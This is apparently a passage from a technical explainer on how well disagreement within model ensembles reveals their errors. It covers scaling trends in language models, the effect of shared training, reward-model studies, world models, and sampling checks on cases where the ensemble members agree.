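The same limit applies to language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how much of a model's missing knowledge an ensemble can detect. Part of a language model's loss is irreducible, because no model could predict every next word with certainty. They split the rest in two:

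visible part = average loss of the members − loss of their combined prediction

invisible part = loss of the combined prediction − irreducible loss

Suppose the members have an average loss of 1.00, their combined prediction has a loss of 0.97, and the irreducible loss is 0.80. Of the 0.20 avoidable loss, 0.03 (15%) is visible as disagreement between members, and the other 0.17 is invisible. The researchers combine predictions by averaging the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescaling, so the visible part is zero when all members agree.

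They applied this to several families of public models, most of which had copies that differed only in their seed. Disagreement fell roughly as N^−0.12 in the slowest case and N^−0.20 in the fastest, where N is the number of weights. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 24 to 37%. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents from −0.24 to −0.33, which means a reduction of 42 to 53% for the same increase in size.

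Larger models disagree less with each other, but their disagreement should account for a growing share of their error. The evidence for the first result is stronger, because the second depends on the irreducible loss, which researchers can only estimate. Under some estimates, the share grows very slowly. For one model family, the comparison was also between different generations of Qwen models, which differ in much more than their seed.

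More shared training leaves less disagreement. In small models that predict text one character at a time, the researchers trained a single network for part of a run, then continued it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully independent runs, the share of disagreement lost was about

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

The table gives the values from this formula at the four branching points they tested.

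| Training shared | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

Low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four at the last branching point, to roughly 8 to 15% of the disagreement between independent runs. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share nearly all their training, so their agreement is weak evidence that independently pretrained models would agree. These percentages may not apply to reward models, because fine-tuning a reward model changes the task as well as the data order.

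Developers can also train the members to disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for similar predictions, and disagreement rose at every model size. But the individual members got worse, which cancelled most of the benefit to the combined prediction.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, directly tested disagreement within an ensemble of reward models that compare summaries. All members started from the same pretrained language model. Each had its own random last layer, and its whole network was fine-tuned on a different random half of the comparisons. The researchers took their labels from another reward model, trained on the full dataset, so that they would know the right answers exactly.

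Disagreement between ensemble members was only weakly related to error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. Even an ideal uncertainty estimate would not correlate perfectly with error, because it predicts only the typical size of an error, and a particular error may be small by luck. Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 human comparisons to train on, but the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on comparisons chosen at random.

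The ensemble's combined predictions were still well calibrated, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the problem. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' later results on pretraining seeds fit this explanation, as does the finding that models disagree less when they share training. Gleave and Irving did not test the explanation, and their study covered only summarisation.

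In world models, disagreement between seeds can track prediction error well on familiar inputs but poorly on others. For five seeds of one world model, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.678 when the actions came from a policy doing its task, and 0.027 when they were random. Disagreement was therefore least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would be most useful to a planner. Combining it with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked errors better overall. Disagreement can also be too small relative to the actual error. In one of Singh's comparisons, even independently seeded robot world models were overconfident by a factor of 5.2 at 100 steps.

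*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items, such as traffic sensors on connected roads. Independently trained copies gave nearly the same predictions even on shifted data, where their errors grew. The paper links this agreement to the way such networks smooth information across neighbouring items.

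### Exploring, and checking unanimous answers

High disagreement between two networks is stronger evidence about their error rate than low disagreement. When each question has one right answer, their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. Calculating this lower limit requires no labels and no assumption about calibration. Agreement gives no corresponding upper limit on the error rate.

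Disagreement can also help an agent decide where to explore. An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly may get stuck at a source of pure noise, which it can never learn to predict. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus for information gain, the amount an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about how the environment works. They prove that this bonus fades to zero as the agent learns, and use ensembles as one way to approximate it. But if a shared error makes all the models in an ensemble agree about an unexplored region, the agent gets no bonus for going there.

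To rely on agreement, a developer has to check cases on which the networks agree. For reward models, the developer takes a random sample of the responses that every network scores highly and has people or an exact test judge them. If none of 300 sampled responses is bad, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all such high-scoring responses are bad. For world models, the developer can use a robot or trusted simulator to carry out a sample of the plans that every network predicts will succeed.

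The sample used to check for shared errors should come from the policy or planner after optimisation, since optimisation can make a rare shared error common. The check also has to be independent of whatever caused the error. If the people who labelled the training data wrongly preferred lists, they will probably miss the reward models' mistake when they judge the policy's lists.
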